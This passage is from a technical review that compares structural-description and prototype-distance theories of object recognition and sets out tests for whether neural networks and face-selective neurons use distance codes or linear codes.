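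Biederman argued that two or three geons should identify most objects. This argument assumes that real objects are spread fairly evenly over the possible combinations of geons and relations. Four-legged animals don't fit that assumption, because a horse, a camel and a giraffe have much the same large parts in much the same relations, though their proportions differ considerably. The theory implies that people should be slower to distinguish objects that differ only in proportions.

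In the last step, the visual system compares the description with those in memory. A partial match counts in proportion to how much the two descriptions share, so a chair missing one leg can still be recognised as a chair. Biederman and colleagues tested this by showing 48 people line drawings of common objects for a tenth of a second each, with some parts left out. An aeroplane needed nine parts to look complete, but one version had only the fuselage and wings. When objects with six or nine parts appeared with only three or four, people still named almost 90% correctly. The experimenters had kept the largest or most distinctive parts, so removing arbitrary parts might reduce accuracy more.

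Another experiment removed pieces of the outline instead of whole parts. Given enough time, people could name most of the objects if the gaps fell in the middle of smooth edges. When the gaps fell at the concavities, so that the remaining lines seemed to run smoothly from one part into the next, the median error rate was 100%, even after five seconds of viewing. Removing the corners without creating such false connections left error rates below 10% after three-quarters of a second. False parts seem more harmful than missing lines. This is good evidence that people use parts of some kind, but, as Biederman acknowledged, none of the experiments tested his particular set of geons.

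### The binding problem

The binding problem makes it hard to build a structural description out of simple units such as neurons. Suppose a network has one unit each for "cone", "brick", "above" and "below". A cone standing on a brick activates all four, and so does a brick standing on a cone. The active units represent the right parts and relations, but not which relation belongs to which part.

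One solution is to have a separate unit for every combination, such as "cone above brick". By Biederman's count, pairs of geons alone would need about 75,000 units. The units for "cone above brick" and "cone beside brick" would also have nothing in common, so the network could not directly represent that both objects contain a cone.

In 1992, John Hummel and Biederman built a network that keeps the separate units and groups them by when they fire. For a cone on a brick, the units for "cone" and "above" fire together, then those for "brick" and "below", and the two pairs continue to alternate. For a brick on a cone, "brick" fires with "above" instead. The same four units can therefore describe both objects.

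The network starts from a line drawing, and its first layers have units for edges and for the corners where edges meet. Fast connections make these units fire together when their edges line up or share a corner, as the edges of a single geon do. Units for the geon's attributes, such as a straight axis or a curved cross-section, fire in time with the edges that activate them. Relation units compare the geons' positions, sizes and orientations, and each fires in time with the geon it describes. Units in the next layer learn combinations of attributes and relations that occur at the same moment, such as a cone above something larger. The final layer adds these up over several moments to identify the object.

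Hummel and Biederman trained the network on a single view of each of ten simple objects. It then recognised them in new positions, at new sizes, in mirror image and after rotation in depth, as long as the same parts remained visible. It did worse, as people do, when the drawing was rotated in the picture plane, which can turn "above" into "beside".

Ten line drawings are a small test, and the method has limits. A unit for "above" doesn't specify what the part is above, which could cause confusion in an object with many parts. Only a few groups can take turns before their firing starts to overlap. Researchers also disagree about whether brains bind features by timing. An ordinary image classifier doesn't, because each of its units produces just one number per image, so it would have to bind parts to relations in some other way.

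### Are parts and relations necessary?

Biederman begins his case for parts with a nonsense object, which he drew out of blocks, a funnel, an arc and some pipes. He reported that almost everyone divides it at the same places and describes the pieces in the same terms. After a while, they may also notice that it looks like a poor version of a hot-dog cart. Chorus can also describe a new object by its distances to familiar ones, but those distances would give only the resemblance to a cart, not the list of pieces.

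Much of the argument has been about recognising new objects when they are rotated in depth, which Biederman (2001) identified as the centre of the apparent controversy. Supporters of stored views relied on experiments with unfamiliar objects such as bent paper clips, which people recognise more slowly and less accurately from a new viewpoint. Biederman and Peter Gerhardstein found little or no such effect when the objects differed in a non-accidental property. The two results are compatible because bent paper clips have the same kinds of parts and differ mainly in their angles, so qualitative properties do little to distinguish them. When one object has a distinctive property, such as a curved part where the others have straight ones, that property alone may be enough to recognise it from a new viewpoint. Biederman and Gerhardstein's result is therefore stronger evidence that people use qualitative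 properties than that they use a full list of parts and relations.

Structural descriptions also provide what philosophers call systematicity. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Edelman and Intrator (2001), in *Towards structural systematicity in distributed, statically bound visual representations*, give a visual counterpart in which anyone who can make sense of a picture of a man on a donkey should also be able to make sense of one of a donkey on a man. Hummel argued that a system that codes only whole shapes could learn to tell a circle above a square from a square above a circle, but probably couldn't report that the two have the same parts.

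Edelman and Nathan Intrator agreed that a structural description is systematic, but argued that other representations can be too. They compared the opposite view to concluding that birds must be lighter than air because they fly. They also doubted that objects require much systematicity. A face is always the same arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth, and outside the laboratory people almost never need to represent those features in another order. This is reasonable for faces, but not for mugs and buckets, which are both common and arrange similar parts differently. Chorus could distinguish the two by having a prototype for each, but it wouldn't represent the fact that both have a handle, which is useful to know when picking one up.

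Edelman's most practical objection was that nobody could reliably find the parts in real images. Objects such as boots, apples and worms have no obvious division into parts, and others can be divided in several ways. A later version of Hummel's network avoided this difficulty by starting from symbolic descriptions of line drawings. Computer vision systems of the time that represented an object's structure mostly combined statistical evidence from many image snippets instead of first naming each part. The objection has less force against networks that learn their own features from millions of photographs, but whether those networks learn anything like parts has to be tested.

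Edelman and Intrator conceded that a system that can represent a chair to the left of a table must also be able to represent a table to the left of a chair, and that it should recognise a head as a head on both a cow and a pig. Edelman and Shahbazi acknowledged that the original Chorus work had not dealt with scenes or with objects made of parts. Even at the height of the dispute, Edelman (1997) had suggested in *Computational Theories of Object Recognition* combining structural descriptions with similarities to reference shapes and two other approaches.

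### Two compromises

Edelman and Intrator's compromise, the Chorus of Fragments, implements Edelman's earlier idea of modules for fragments, each tied to a region of the visual field. They compared the visual field to a corkboard with pieces of shapes pinned to it. A circle above a square produces circle-like responses in the upper region and square-like responses in the lower one. The network needs no unit for "above" and no synchrony, because the position of each response shows where the fragment belongs.

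A small version was trained on five images, each with one digit above another: 1 over 6, 2 over 7, 3 over 8, 4 over 9 and 5 over 0. Five units covered the upper region and five the lower. Tested on all 100 possible pairs, centred in the image, it identified both digits every time. For example, it could read 6 over 3, although in training 6 had appeared only as the lower digit and 3 only as the upper one.

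This required less generalisation than it seems. During training, Edelman and Intrator shifted each image up and down to imitate eye movements, so the upper units had received a 6 whenever the pair moved up. The network had to handle new combinations of digits, but it didn't have to recognise a digit in a region where that digit had never appeared.

Letters were a harder test because the network had learned only digits and had to describe each letter by its similarity to them. Edelman and Intrator compared the responses to E over I with those to I over E, after swapping the upper and lower halves of one set. Across all pairs of letters, the average correlation was 0.71, compared with 0 for random numbers. Random numbers are a weak baseline, because the responses to two unrelated letters may also be correlated. A classifier trained on half of the responses provided better evidence, identifying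 85.3% of the letters in the other half.

Binding by position also predicts that people should find it harder to recognise how a shape's parts are arranged when the shape moves elsewhere in the visual field, because different units then respond to it. Marcus Dill and Edelman tested this with unfamiliar animal-like shapes. People did equally well in a new position when a local detail, such as the thickness of a limb, distinguished the shapes, but not when only the arrangement of the parts did. This counts against relations that are wholly independent of position, like those in the 1992 network. Hummel moved towards the same compromise in 2001, when he kept synchrony in his network but added binding by position. Binding by position is faster than synchrony and doesn't require attention, but it tolerates fewer changes in the object.

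The Chorus of Relational Descriptors, which Edelman and Shahbazi introduced in 2012, records positions relative to an object instead. It stores one record of a scene for each object in it. If a lamp is above a book, the model files one record under the lamp, with the book and its direction from the lamp, and another under the book, with the lamp and its direction from the book. It describes each object by its similarities to ten shape prototypes, and the layout, including relations such as "above", by its similarities to ten sample layouts. A record of a two-object scene is therefore a list of 30 numbers.

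Edelman and Shahbazi tested the model on scenes with two objects against a black background. As they moved one object away from the other in steps of 10 pixels, the difference the model measured between the scenes rose gradually, in line with an earlier experiment on people. Exchanging the two objects changed the representation more than moving both together did, which matches a brain-imaging study. But this second result largely follows from the design, because moving both objects together leaves their relative position unchanged. The model also found the objects by selecting the brightest patches of a preset size. That method works on a black background but not in a cluttered scene such as a kitchen, so the tests avoided the problem that Edelman had raised against geons.

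### Where the predictions differ

The clearest way to tell the accounts apart is to compare a metric change with a qualitative change of equal size. For example, a mug's curved handle could become slightly more curved, or a straight-sided mug could begin to bulge. On Biederman's account, the bulge should matter much more because it replaces one geon with another, whereas a plain distance code should respond about equally to both changes.

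"Equal size" has to be measured outside the representation under test, for example by the difference in pixels or in the responses of simple edge filters. Even then, a strong response to the bulge would not rule out Chorus. Its modules learn to ignore some differences in the measurements, and the differences that come from viewpoint are mostly metric, so training could make a distance code more sensitive to qualitative changes than to metric ones. Rearranging the parts provides a second test, because the accounts also differ on what two objects with the same parts have in common. The table gives the predictions of each account in its simplest form.

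| Change to the object | Geons and relations | Chorus of Prototypes, with whole objects | Fragments or objects with positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric change, such as a slightly longer handle | Little or no change in the description | Small, gradual change in the distances | Small, gradual change in the responses to the handle |
| Qualitative change of equal size, such as straight sides that begin to bulge | Large change, because one geon replaces another | About the same as for the metric change | About the same as for the metric change |
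| Rearranged parts, such as a handle moved from the side to the top | Same geons in new relations, so a different object with recognisably shared parts | A different overall shape, with no record of the shared parts | Similar responses to each part, but in new positions |
| Novel object | Full description if it divides into geons, even if it resembles nothing familiar | A new pattern of distances, most informative when familiar objects are similar | Each piece described by its similarity to familiar pieces, along with its position |
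| Missing part | Partial match, with the remaining geons unchanged | All the distances may shift, and more so for a larger part | Change mainly where the part was |

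## How can a distance code be told apart from a linear one?

Comparing metric changes with qualitative ones can distinguish Edelman's theory from Biederman's. A simpler alternative to both is that a network only computes weighted sums of its activations, with no special points in the space. In nearly every image classifier, the last layer scores each category with a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, and the classifier picks the category with the highest score. This rule is hard to tell apart from one that compares distances, because the two are often the same calculation.

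### Why choosing the nearest prototype is a linear rule

The squared distance from an activation vector **x** to a prototype **p** expands to

‖**x** − **p**‖² = ‖**x**‖² − 2**p** · **x** + ‖**p**‖².

The first term doesn't involve the prototype. It therefore cancels when we compare the distances to two prototypes **p** and **q**, and **x** is nearer to **p** exactly when

2(**p** − **q**) · **x** > ‖**p**‖² − ‖**q**‖².

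The left side is a weighted sum of the activations and the right side is a fixed number. With **p** = (4, 0) and **q** = (0, 2), the rule is 8x₁ − 4x₂ > 12. The left side is 20 at the point (3, 1), so the rule assigns the point to **p**. This agrees with the squared distances, which are 2 to **p** and 10 to **q**.

The reverse also works. Suppose a classifier gives category *k* the score **w**ₖ · **x** + bₖ. If we place a prototype at **p**ₖ = **w**ₖ/2, the score equals

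‖**x**‖² − ‖**x** − **p**ₖ‖² + oₖ, where oₖ = bₖ + ‖**p**ₖ‖².

Since ‖**x**‖² is the same for every category, the winner is the category with the smallest squared distance after subtracting its offset oₖ. A larger offset therefore gives a category an advantage. Adding the same vector to every **w**ₖ changes all the scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the decision, but it does move the prototypes and change their offsets. If a layer has more activations than there are categories, some choice of vector will usually make all the offsets equal, which removes the advantage.

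Almost any classifier can be described as comparing distances to prototypes if the prototypes can be placed anywhere, even far from the images of their category. The claim that a model compares distances to prototypes is testable only if it specifies where the prototypes are, for example at the category centroids.

Accuracy does little to show which description is right. Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, replaced the linear last layer of two image classifiers with one that compares distances to a single learned centre per category. They trained both versions on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten categories. With either last layer, average accuracy was 90.3% for one classifier and 92.3% for the other.

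The equivalence no longer holds if each prototype has its own scale. For example, if two prototypes are at 0 and 4 on a line, and distances to the second are divided by three because its category is more varied, only the points between −2 and 1 belong to the first category. A single linear boundary can't separate that interval from the points on both sides of it. Singh and colleagues also trained networks with a separate spread for each category, but average accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the linear version.

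### Distances to random points

Many analyses first rescale every activation vector to length 1. The squared distance to **p** is then

‖**x** − **p**‖² = 1 + ‖**p**‖² − 2**p** · **x**,

which is an affine function of the activations, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. A linear probe with weights −2**p** recovers it exactly. This works as well for a point picked at random as for the centroid of all giraffes. A weighted sum of many such squared distances is also just another weighted sum of the activations, so even a readout that uses the whole list, as Chorus requires, can be linear.

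Without the rescaling, a linear probe can still recover the difference between the squared distances to any two points, but it can't recover each squared distance separately unless the vectors' lengths barely vary. With or without the rescaling, a probe that reads out prototype distances doesn't by itself show that the model uses a distance code. Distances to enough random points would even determine the activation vector completely, as in the Chorus Transform.

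One remedy is to compute each image's distances to the prototypes and to an equal number of random points, fit the same kind of readout to each set of distances, and compare the results on new images. Averages of randomly grouped images make a poor control, because they all lie close to the overall average and so give nearly identical distances. Single images drawn at random are better, as are artificial points with the same variances and correlations as the activations.

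Prototypes may beat random points even if the code is linear. The centroids differ from one another in the directions that separate the categories, and a linear account also predicts that those directions are useful. A fair comparison would therefore include a linear model with the same number of weighted sums, chosen by training.

Another control shuffles the prototypes so that, for example, the label "giraffe" gets the lorry centroid. Shuffling has no effect if the researcher refits the readout, because the readout receives the same distances in a different order. The control is therefore useful only for predictions that involve no refitting, such as the prediction that images closer to the giraffe centroid are more typical giraffes.

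### What several prototypes per category add

Suppose category A has prototypes at −2 and 2 on a line and category B has one at 0. The nearest-prototype rule assigns everything between −1 and 1 to B and everything else to A. A single linear boundary can't do this, because it puts all the points on one side into the same category. If a third of the images cluster around each prototype, it can get at most about two thirds of them right.

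One possible test is to look for a layer where several prototypes per category succeed and a linear readout fails. The result applies only to that layer, because a linear readout may succeed in the next one. For example, two units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) add up to |x|, which folds the line at 0 and brings together the two halves of A on either side of it. A linear boundary at |x| = 1 is then enough to separate A from the rest.

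Whether a linear boundary can separate A's prototypes from B's also depends on the number of dimensions. It can't separate the three prototypes here because they lie on one line, with B's between A's. If B's prototype moved to (0, 3) in a plane, with A's at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), a straight line could separate them. In general, a linear boundary in *d* dimensions can divide *d* + 1 points into any two groups, provided the points are in general position. In AlexNet's layer of 4,096 activations, it could divide 4,097 cluster centres this way. Real clusters have width and may overlap, but a network with a wide layer will rarely need a nearest-of-several rule. When Singh and colleagues allowed several centres per category, average accuracy rose only to 90.4% and 92.5%.

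### Moving past the prototype

A more promising test is to move an image's activation vector towards a prototype and then past it in the same direction. A linear score keeps rising throughout, while similarity to the prototype should peak when the vector reaches it and then fall.

The choice of measurement matters. In the table, the category's prototype is at 4 on a line and a rival category's prototype is at 0. The "lead" is how much closer the vector is to the first prototype than to the second.

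| Position of the vector | Linear score | Closeness to the prototype (minus the distance) | Lead over the rival, plain distances | Lead over the rival, squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −16 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 6 | −2 | 4 | 32 |
| 8 | 8 | −4 | 4 | 48 |

As a vector moves past a category's prototype, its closeness to that prototype falls, but the category's lead over other categories does not. The lead levels off when measured in plain distances and keeps growing when measured in squared distances, just as it does with a linear score. A classifier's probabilities usually depend only on the differences between its category scores, so a model that compared squared distances could become ever more confident as the vector moved further past the prototype. The test therefore needs a quantity that isn't a comparison between categories,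 such as the response of a single unit.

Rescaling the vectors to length 1 causes a different difficulty. Vectors of fixed length can differ only in direction, so a linear score also has a peak, where the vector points in the same direction as the weights. A peak alone is therefore not evidence of a distance code, and it is more informative to check whether the peak falls at the category's centroid.

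A fall in the response could also mean that the push produced a vector unlike that of any real image. Moving equally far from the prototype in other directions would help check this. A steady rise does not rule out a prototype either, because the prototype may lie beyond the range tested.

Recordings from monkeys illustrate that last problem. *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe* (Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone, 2009) found that cells in a face-selective area were tuned to the geometry of facial features, such as the distance between the eyes in a cartoon face. The tuning was most often ramp-shaped, rising from one extreme of a feature to the other. Both a linear code and a distance code whose prototype has extreme features predict this. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes similar graded responses to natural images, along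 an axis from the image that activates a neuron least to the one that activates it most. Because the axis ends at the most activating image, these responses can't show whether activation would fall beyond it.

### Moves that keep the distances fixed

One of Edelman's 1998 predictions for testing Chorus is that a change of shape should matter more if it alters the shape's distances to the reference shapes than if it preserves the relative sizes of those distances. He reported that preliminary results agreed.

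The same idea applies to activation vectors. Suppose the reference points are (0, 0) and (6, 0), and an image is at (3, 4), which is 5 units from each. Moving the image 8 units to (3, −4) leaves both distances at 5. Moving it 8 units to (11, 4) instead changes them to 11.7 and 6.4. The output of later computation that depends only on these two distances should stay the same after the first move and change after the second. A linear readout that uses only the second coordinate would change only after the first move.

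These moves are most informative when the vectors can vary in length. If their length is fixed, keeping the distance to a point constant is the same as keeping a weighted sum constant, so the distance account and a linear account with matching weights make the same prediction. In that case, the test can show which directions matter, but not whether the network uses distances.

Edelman's other predictions are less direct. He predicted that the errors in a person's mental map of one set of shapes should help predict the errors for another set, and that a model with reference points should do this better than a general-purpose warping of the space. Testing this in a network would mean estimating the prototypes from some images and using them to predict distortions in the arrangement of others. He also expected that seeing a shape would speed up its later recognition more if the shape was familiar,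 even if it was an "impossible" object that couldn't exist in three dimensions. This has no simple counterpart in a network with frozen weights, which normally keeps no trace of the previous image.

### Tuning across the preferred axis

The most thorough test of this kind comes from neuroscience. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, asked whether face-selective cells in macaque monkeys measure a face's distance from a stored exemplar or its position along an axis. In the notation of *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, the axis account gives a cell's response as

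r = **c** · **f** + c₀,

where **f** lists the features of the face, **c** is the cell's preferred axis and c₀ is a constant. Changing the face at right angles to **c** should leave the response unchanged. If the cell measures distance to an exemplar, its response should fall off in those directions too.

Chang and Tsao built a 50-dimensional face space from 200 photographs. Half the dimensions described the positions of features, such as the hairline, and half described appearance after the features had been aligned. They showed two monkeys 2,000 artificial faces from this space and recorded from 205 cells. They calculated each cell's preferred axis by averaging the faces that made it fire, weighted by how strongly it fired. Each cell's response rose steadily along its axis and changed little in directions perpendicular to it.

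Simulated cells that measured distance to one exemplar, with the same noise and selectivity as the real cells, had clear bell-shaped tuning across the axis. A second kind of simulated cell, which resembled Edelman's modules, had this tuning too. It stored 81 images of one person, from nine viewpoints at nine positions, and responded according to the best match. An exemplar cell's tuning could look flatter if the cell gave less weight to differences across the axis, but the real cells had flatter tuning than the simulated ones even when the weights differed by a factor of eight.

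In a more demanding version of the test, Chang and Tsao measured the preferred axis of each of 22 cells during the recording session and generated 144 new faces for each cell that varied along and across its axis. Responses varied only 8.5% as much across the axis as along it. Faces that looked very different could produce the same response, which explains why some cells that seemed to recognise particular people also responded to others who looked nothing like them.

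They also fitted both accounts to the responses of 32 cells, using 1,900 faces, and tested them on another 100. They adjusted each account's predicted responses with an equally flexible curve. The axis account explained 56.9% of the variance and the exemplar account 41.7%. Half of a cell's trials predicted only about 71% of the variance in the other half, so the axis account came fairly close to the limit set by noise.

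An exemplar could be no further from the average face than twice the usual distance of a real face. Without some such limit, the comparison could not separate the two accounts, because the exemplar account can closely approximate the axis account. If an exemplar is 100 units away, moving 3 units directly towards it changes the distance by 3, while moving 3 units at right angles to that line changes it by less than 0.05. Distance to a very remote point is almost a linear function of position, so a distance account must specify how near its reference points are.

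Chang and Tsao ran the same comparison on a small artificial network they had trained to identify 500 people from different viewpoints. The axis account explained 80.0% of the variance in the final units' responses and the exemplar account 67.5%, although they had thought each unit might respond to faces near one of the 500. This is direct evidence against distance-like units in one trained network, but a network for identifying faces may not be typical of those trained on a thousand kinds of object.

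Their simulations also show why a test has to look at single units, since a population of pure distance units can look linear when summarized. They simulated 2,000 cells that each measured distance to one face, and extracted the principal components, the weighted combinations of cells that capture the most variation. Weighted sums of facial features predicted the first 40 components very well, although the individual cells were much less linear.

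Other work broadly supports axes over exemplars in the brain. In *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*, exemplar models predicted activity in a face-selective area of the human brain less well than a model with ramp-shaped tuning. But a model built from simple image filters did about as well as the ramp model, and the advantage of both over the exemplar models depended on how the researchers modelled the averaging of many neurons in a brain scan. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* found axes for objects too. Weighted sums of a deep network's features predicted responses at 41% of recording channels in the left fusiform gyrus and 44% in the right, although a good linear fit alone doesn't rule out a code based on distances to remote points.

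A cell's axis may not be fixed. According to *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, face cells' axis for faces at first matched their axis for other objects, then switched to an unrelated one about a tenth of a second after the image appeared. In a commentary on Chang and Tsao's study, Rossion and Taubert (2017) rejected the claim that it had cracked the code for recognising faces. They called the alternative of one neuron per face a straw man. The straw man objection doesn't apply to the comparison with graded exemplar cells, which respond to many faces in proportion to their similarity to an exemplar.

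### Distance or strength of activation?

In *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, Oursland (2024) tried to distinguish the two codes in artificial networks by examining what a small activation means. Oursland argued that activations measure distance, so a value near zero indicates a match, whereas on the usual view an activation shows how strongly a feature is present. The experiments used small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. One version used ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero, and the other used units that take the absolute value.

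Oursland then scaled and shifted the hidden units' sums in the trained networks. Multiplying all the sums by anything from 0.1 to 2 left accuracy at about 98% for the ReLU network and 99% for the absolute-value network. But the ReLU network kept its accuracy only for shifts between −3% and +2% of each unit's range, and the absolute-value network only for shifts between −1% and +1%. Oursland took this as evidence for distances, since shifting the sums moves the zero point and scaling them doesn't.

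A linear readout would behave much the same way. Suppose two hidden units have activations 2 and 1, category A's score is the first activation, and category B's score is 1.5 times the second. A wins 2 to 1.5. Doubling both activations doubles both scores, so A still wins, but if 2 is added to each activation, B wins 4.5 to 4. The experiment shows that the networks rely on the relative values of their activations, which both accounts predict. Oursland acknowledged that the results couldn't rule out the usual view, because that view has no agreed mathematical definition.

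This kind of distance also differs from distance to a prototype. The absolute value of **w** · **x** + b, divided by the length of **w**, is the distance from **x** to a flat boundary, and a point on that boundary can be extremely far from any typical image. In Chang and Tsao's test, the unit's response would not change at all in directions perpendicular to its axis. Measuring distance to a point requires combining several such units.

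A second set of experiments in *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (Oursland, 2025) forced networks to use one kind of output or the other. Four networks had outputs that couldn't be negative. In two, the correct digit had to have the largest output. The other two reversed the sign at the end, so the correct digit had to have the smallest output, as it would if outputs were distances to prototypes. The table gives average accuracy over 20 runs.

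| Function applied to the outputs | Correct digit needs the largest output | Correct digit needs the smallest output |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 56.31% | 96.46% |
| Absolute value | 95.95% | 92.25% |

The right-hand column is higher only for ReLU, whereas a general bias toward distances would make it higher in both rows. The ReLU network in the left-hand column failed because a third of its output units had become permanently inactive, which can't happen to absolute-value units. Oursland accepted that the results were more complicated than the original hypothesis.

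Oursland next built a layer that computes the distance to one learned point per digit, with adjustable weights for the dimensions. Accuracy rose from 96.6% for an ordinary ReLU network to between 97.3% and 97.6%. The paper lists the same accuracies for the ordinary networks after 5,000 and 50,000 rounds of training, so some of the gain may come from training the new networks for longer. The new networks did equally well whether the correct digit had to be nearest to its point or furthest from it. Computing distances explicitly is evidently useful for this task, but that isn't evidence that ordinary networks compute them.

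Networks with built-in prototypes could serve a different purpose, as a check on the tests themselves. Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning*, describe several ways of building them. In ProtoPNet, a well-known example, a unit compares part of an image with a stored prototype at squared distance *D* and responds with

log[(D + 1) / (D + ε)],

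where ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.0001, the response is 9.2 at the prototype, 0.69 at a distance of 1 and 0.11 at a distance of 3. Such a unit should pass the overshoot test easily and have a sharp peak across any axis.

Other designs use cosine similarity, which places all the vectors on a sphere and so makes squared distance a linear function again. Li and colleagues note that Euclidean distance becomes less meaningful in very high-dimensional spaces, where all points tend to be far apart. In their own design, HyperPG, each prototype's response peaks at a particular cosine similarity to a reference direction and falls off on either side. If that value is 0, the response is highest for every vector at right angles to the reference direction, so the peak is a ring instead of a point. A test that looked only for a peak at a centroid would miss this prototype, even though its response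 isn't linear.

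## Do probes find one centre per category, several, or a pattern across many?

Distances and weighted sums are hard to tell apart, but a probe can show how many points are needed to describe a category. One centroid is enough if the class's images form a single compact cloud of activation vectors, but a class that splits into separate clouds needs a centroid for each. On Edelman's account, the distances to other classes' centroids matter too. Each possibility would lead to different accuracies for a few simple readouts of the same activations.

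### Four readouts of the same activations

The researcher takes a frozen model's activation vectors for a set of labelled training images and uses them to classify new images in four ways:

- **One centroid per class.** Each new image gets the class of the nearest centroid.
- **K centroids per class.** A clustering method such as k-means divides each class into K groups. It assigns every image to the nearest of K points, moves each point to the average of its images, and repeats. A new image gets the class of the nearest point.
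- **Nearest neighbours.** The closest training images vote on the class.
- **Linear probe.** A trained set of weighted sums, one per class, gives the scores.

The centroids must be computed, and K chosen, without the test images. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) follows a typical protocol for two of the readouts, using ImageNet's training images as the stored examples and its validation images as the test. For nearest neighbours, it scales every activation vector to length 1 and weights each vote by e^(similarity/0.07), so a neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.9 counts about four times as much as one at 0.8. For the linear probe, it standardizes each activation instead. A gap between the two readouts could therefore come from the difference in scaling rather than the shape of the classes. A comparison of all four readouts should use the same scaling for each.

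The readouts also differ in size. For 1,000 classes and 4,096 activations, one centroid per class takes about 4.1 million numbers, and so does a linear probe. Four centroids per class take 16 million, and storing the activations for all 1.28 million ImageNet training images takes more than 5 billion. Although a linear probe is the same size as one centroid per class, it has an advantage because its weights are trained to separate the classes. With enough activations, it can fit arbitrary labels, whereas centroids computed from shuffled labels perform near chance.

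| How a class's images are arranged | Expected pattern of accuracies |
|---|---|
| One compact, round cloud | One centroid does about as well as the other three readouts |
| Several separate clouds | K centroids beat one, and the gain levels off once K reaches the number of clouds |
| One elongated cloud | K centroids beat one, but so does a single centre with a separate spread for each direction |
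| No simple arrangement | Nearest neighbours beat any small number of centroids |

A single elongated cloud is easy to mistake for several clouds. Suppose class A's images lie evenly along a line from (−8, 0) to (8, 0), and class B's along a line from (−6, 2) to (10, 2). Assigning each image to the class of its nearest centroid gets 62.5% of the images right with one centroid per class, 71% with two, and 100% with four. A linear boundary halfway between the lines would also get them all right. Neither class contains distinct subgroups, so the extra centroids help only by approximating the shape of the cloud. A probe with several centroids therefore needs a control with the same number of parameters, such as one centre with its own spread along each axis.

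Testing for a pattern across many classes requires another readout, which receives an image's distances to all the centroids instead of only the nearest. Using all the distances more than halved the errors of Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar's system. A similar gain in a modern network wouldn't by itself be evidence for a distance code, since a linear readout could produce it too.

Controls can at least show whether the particular prototypes matter. *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?* (2026) tests prototypes made from scans of objects, using frozen activations from DINOv2-giant, a large model trained without labels. It compares them with random prototypes, the real prototypes reassigned to other classes, and a linear classifier that has no prototypes. On HOPE, one of the three datasets, the prototypes' advantage depended on which class each one was assigned to. Reassigning the prototypes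 doesn't change any of the set's overall statistics, so those statistics can't explain the result.

### Does a second centre help?

No study discussed here runs all four readouts on the same frozen activations, but several test parts of the comparison. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* proposes clustering each class but does not test the idea. The best evidence from frozen models comes from *Performance of Gaussian Mixture Model Classifiers on Embedded Feature Spaces* (Chopin and Dahyot, 2024), which compares one and two centres per class using activations from CLIP and ImageBind. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and ImageBind extends the method to sound and other kinds of data.

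The classifier represents each class by one or two Gaussians, bell-shaped clouds with a centre and a spread. It scores a class by adding up how probable the image is under each of the class's Gaussians, then weighting the total by how common the class is. A Gaussian can be round, with the same spread in every direction, or stretched, with a separate spread for each axis. In the tests with two Gaussians, a trained linear layer first transformed the activations. These are the ImageNet accuracies when that layer kept the original number of dimensions.

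| Activations | Shape of the Gaussians | One per class | Two per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Round | 79.1% | 80.3% |
| CLIP | Stretched | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| ImageBind | Round | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| ImageBind | Stretched | 82.4% | 82.0% |

A second centre adds 1.2 to 1.4 points when the Gaussians are round and nothing when they are stretched, as we would expect if most classes form one elongated cloud. On CLIP, stretching the single Gaussian helps much more than adding a second one. However, stretching, as implemented, also roughly quadruples the number of parameters, whereas adding a second round Gaussian only doubles it. On ImageBind, the best result, 84.1%, came from one round Gaussian per class without the linear layer.

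Chopin and Dahyot concluded that one Gaussian per class is often enough, and suggested that training a model to match images with captions gathers each class together. Their conclusion is less certain because they report no variation between runs for ImageNet, so a one-point difference may be partly chance. They also trained the centres to improve classification instead of finding them by clustering, so a centre need not lie in the middle of any group of images. Training can also fail to find the best arrangement. With one round Gaussian per class and no linear layer, accuracy on CLIP's activations for handwritten digits was 86.7%, compared with 98.9% for a more flexible Gaussian.

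Wang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids*, built the nearest-centroid rule into the network. Training alternates between clustering each class's activations and adjusting the network so that images move closer to a centroid of their own class than to those of other classes. ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.31% with one centroid per class to 77.80% with four. These networks were 0.24 to 0.32 points more accurate than versions with an ordinary linear last layer. Restricting the centroids to actual training images, so that people could view them, lowered accuracy by 0.12 points.

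Using four times as many centroids adds only half a point. But the network learns its activations together with the rule, so when it has only one centroid per class, it could learn to bring a varied class into one cloud. The clustering also aims for groups of equal size, and every class gets the same number of them. A class that is nine tenths sitting birds and one tenth flying birds would have its sitting birds split up needlessly. The experiment shows that a network can do well with one centre per class, but it is weak evidence about how many an ordinary network has.

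Models trained without labels may learn prototypes that have nothing to do with ImageNet's classes. DINO, a forerunner of DINOv3, learns a large set of prototypes and is trained to assign different views of the same picture to them consistently. *DINO as a von Mises-Fisher mixture model* (2024) interprets this as fitting clusters on the surface of a sphere. Designers choose the number of prototypes. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) found that about 2,000 worked best for a modified version of DINO, and used 8,192 for a dataset with 8,142 classes. Several groups within an ImageNet class could therefore reflect the training method as well as the variety of the photographs.

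### The case for a single centre

For classifiers trained with labels, there is a theoretical reason to expect one centre per class. In 2020, Vardan Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse, which occurs when training continues well after a classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training images. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list its four properties:

1. The last-layer activation vectors of each class gather at the class's centroid.
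2. The centroids become equally long and equally spaced in angle, as measured from their overall average.
3. The weights that the final layer uses to score a class line up with the class's centroid.
4. As a result, the classifier chooses the class with the nearest centroid.

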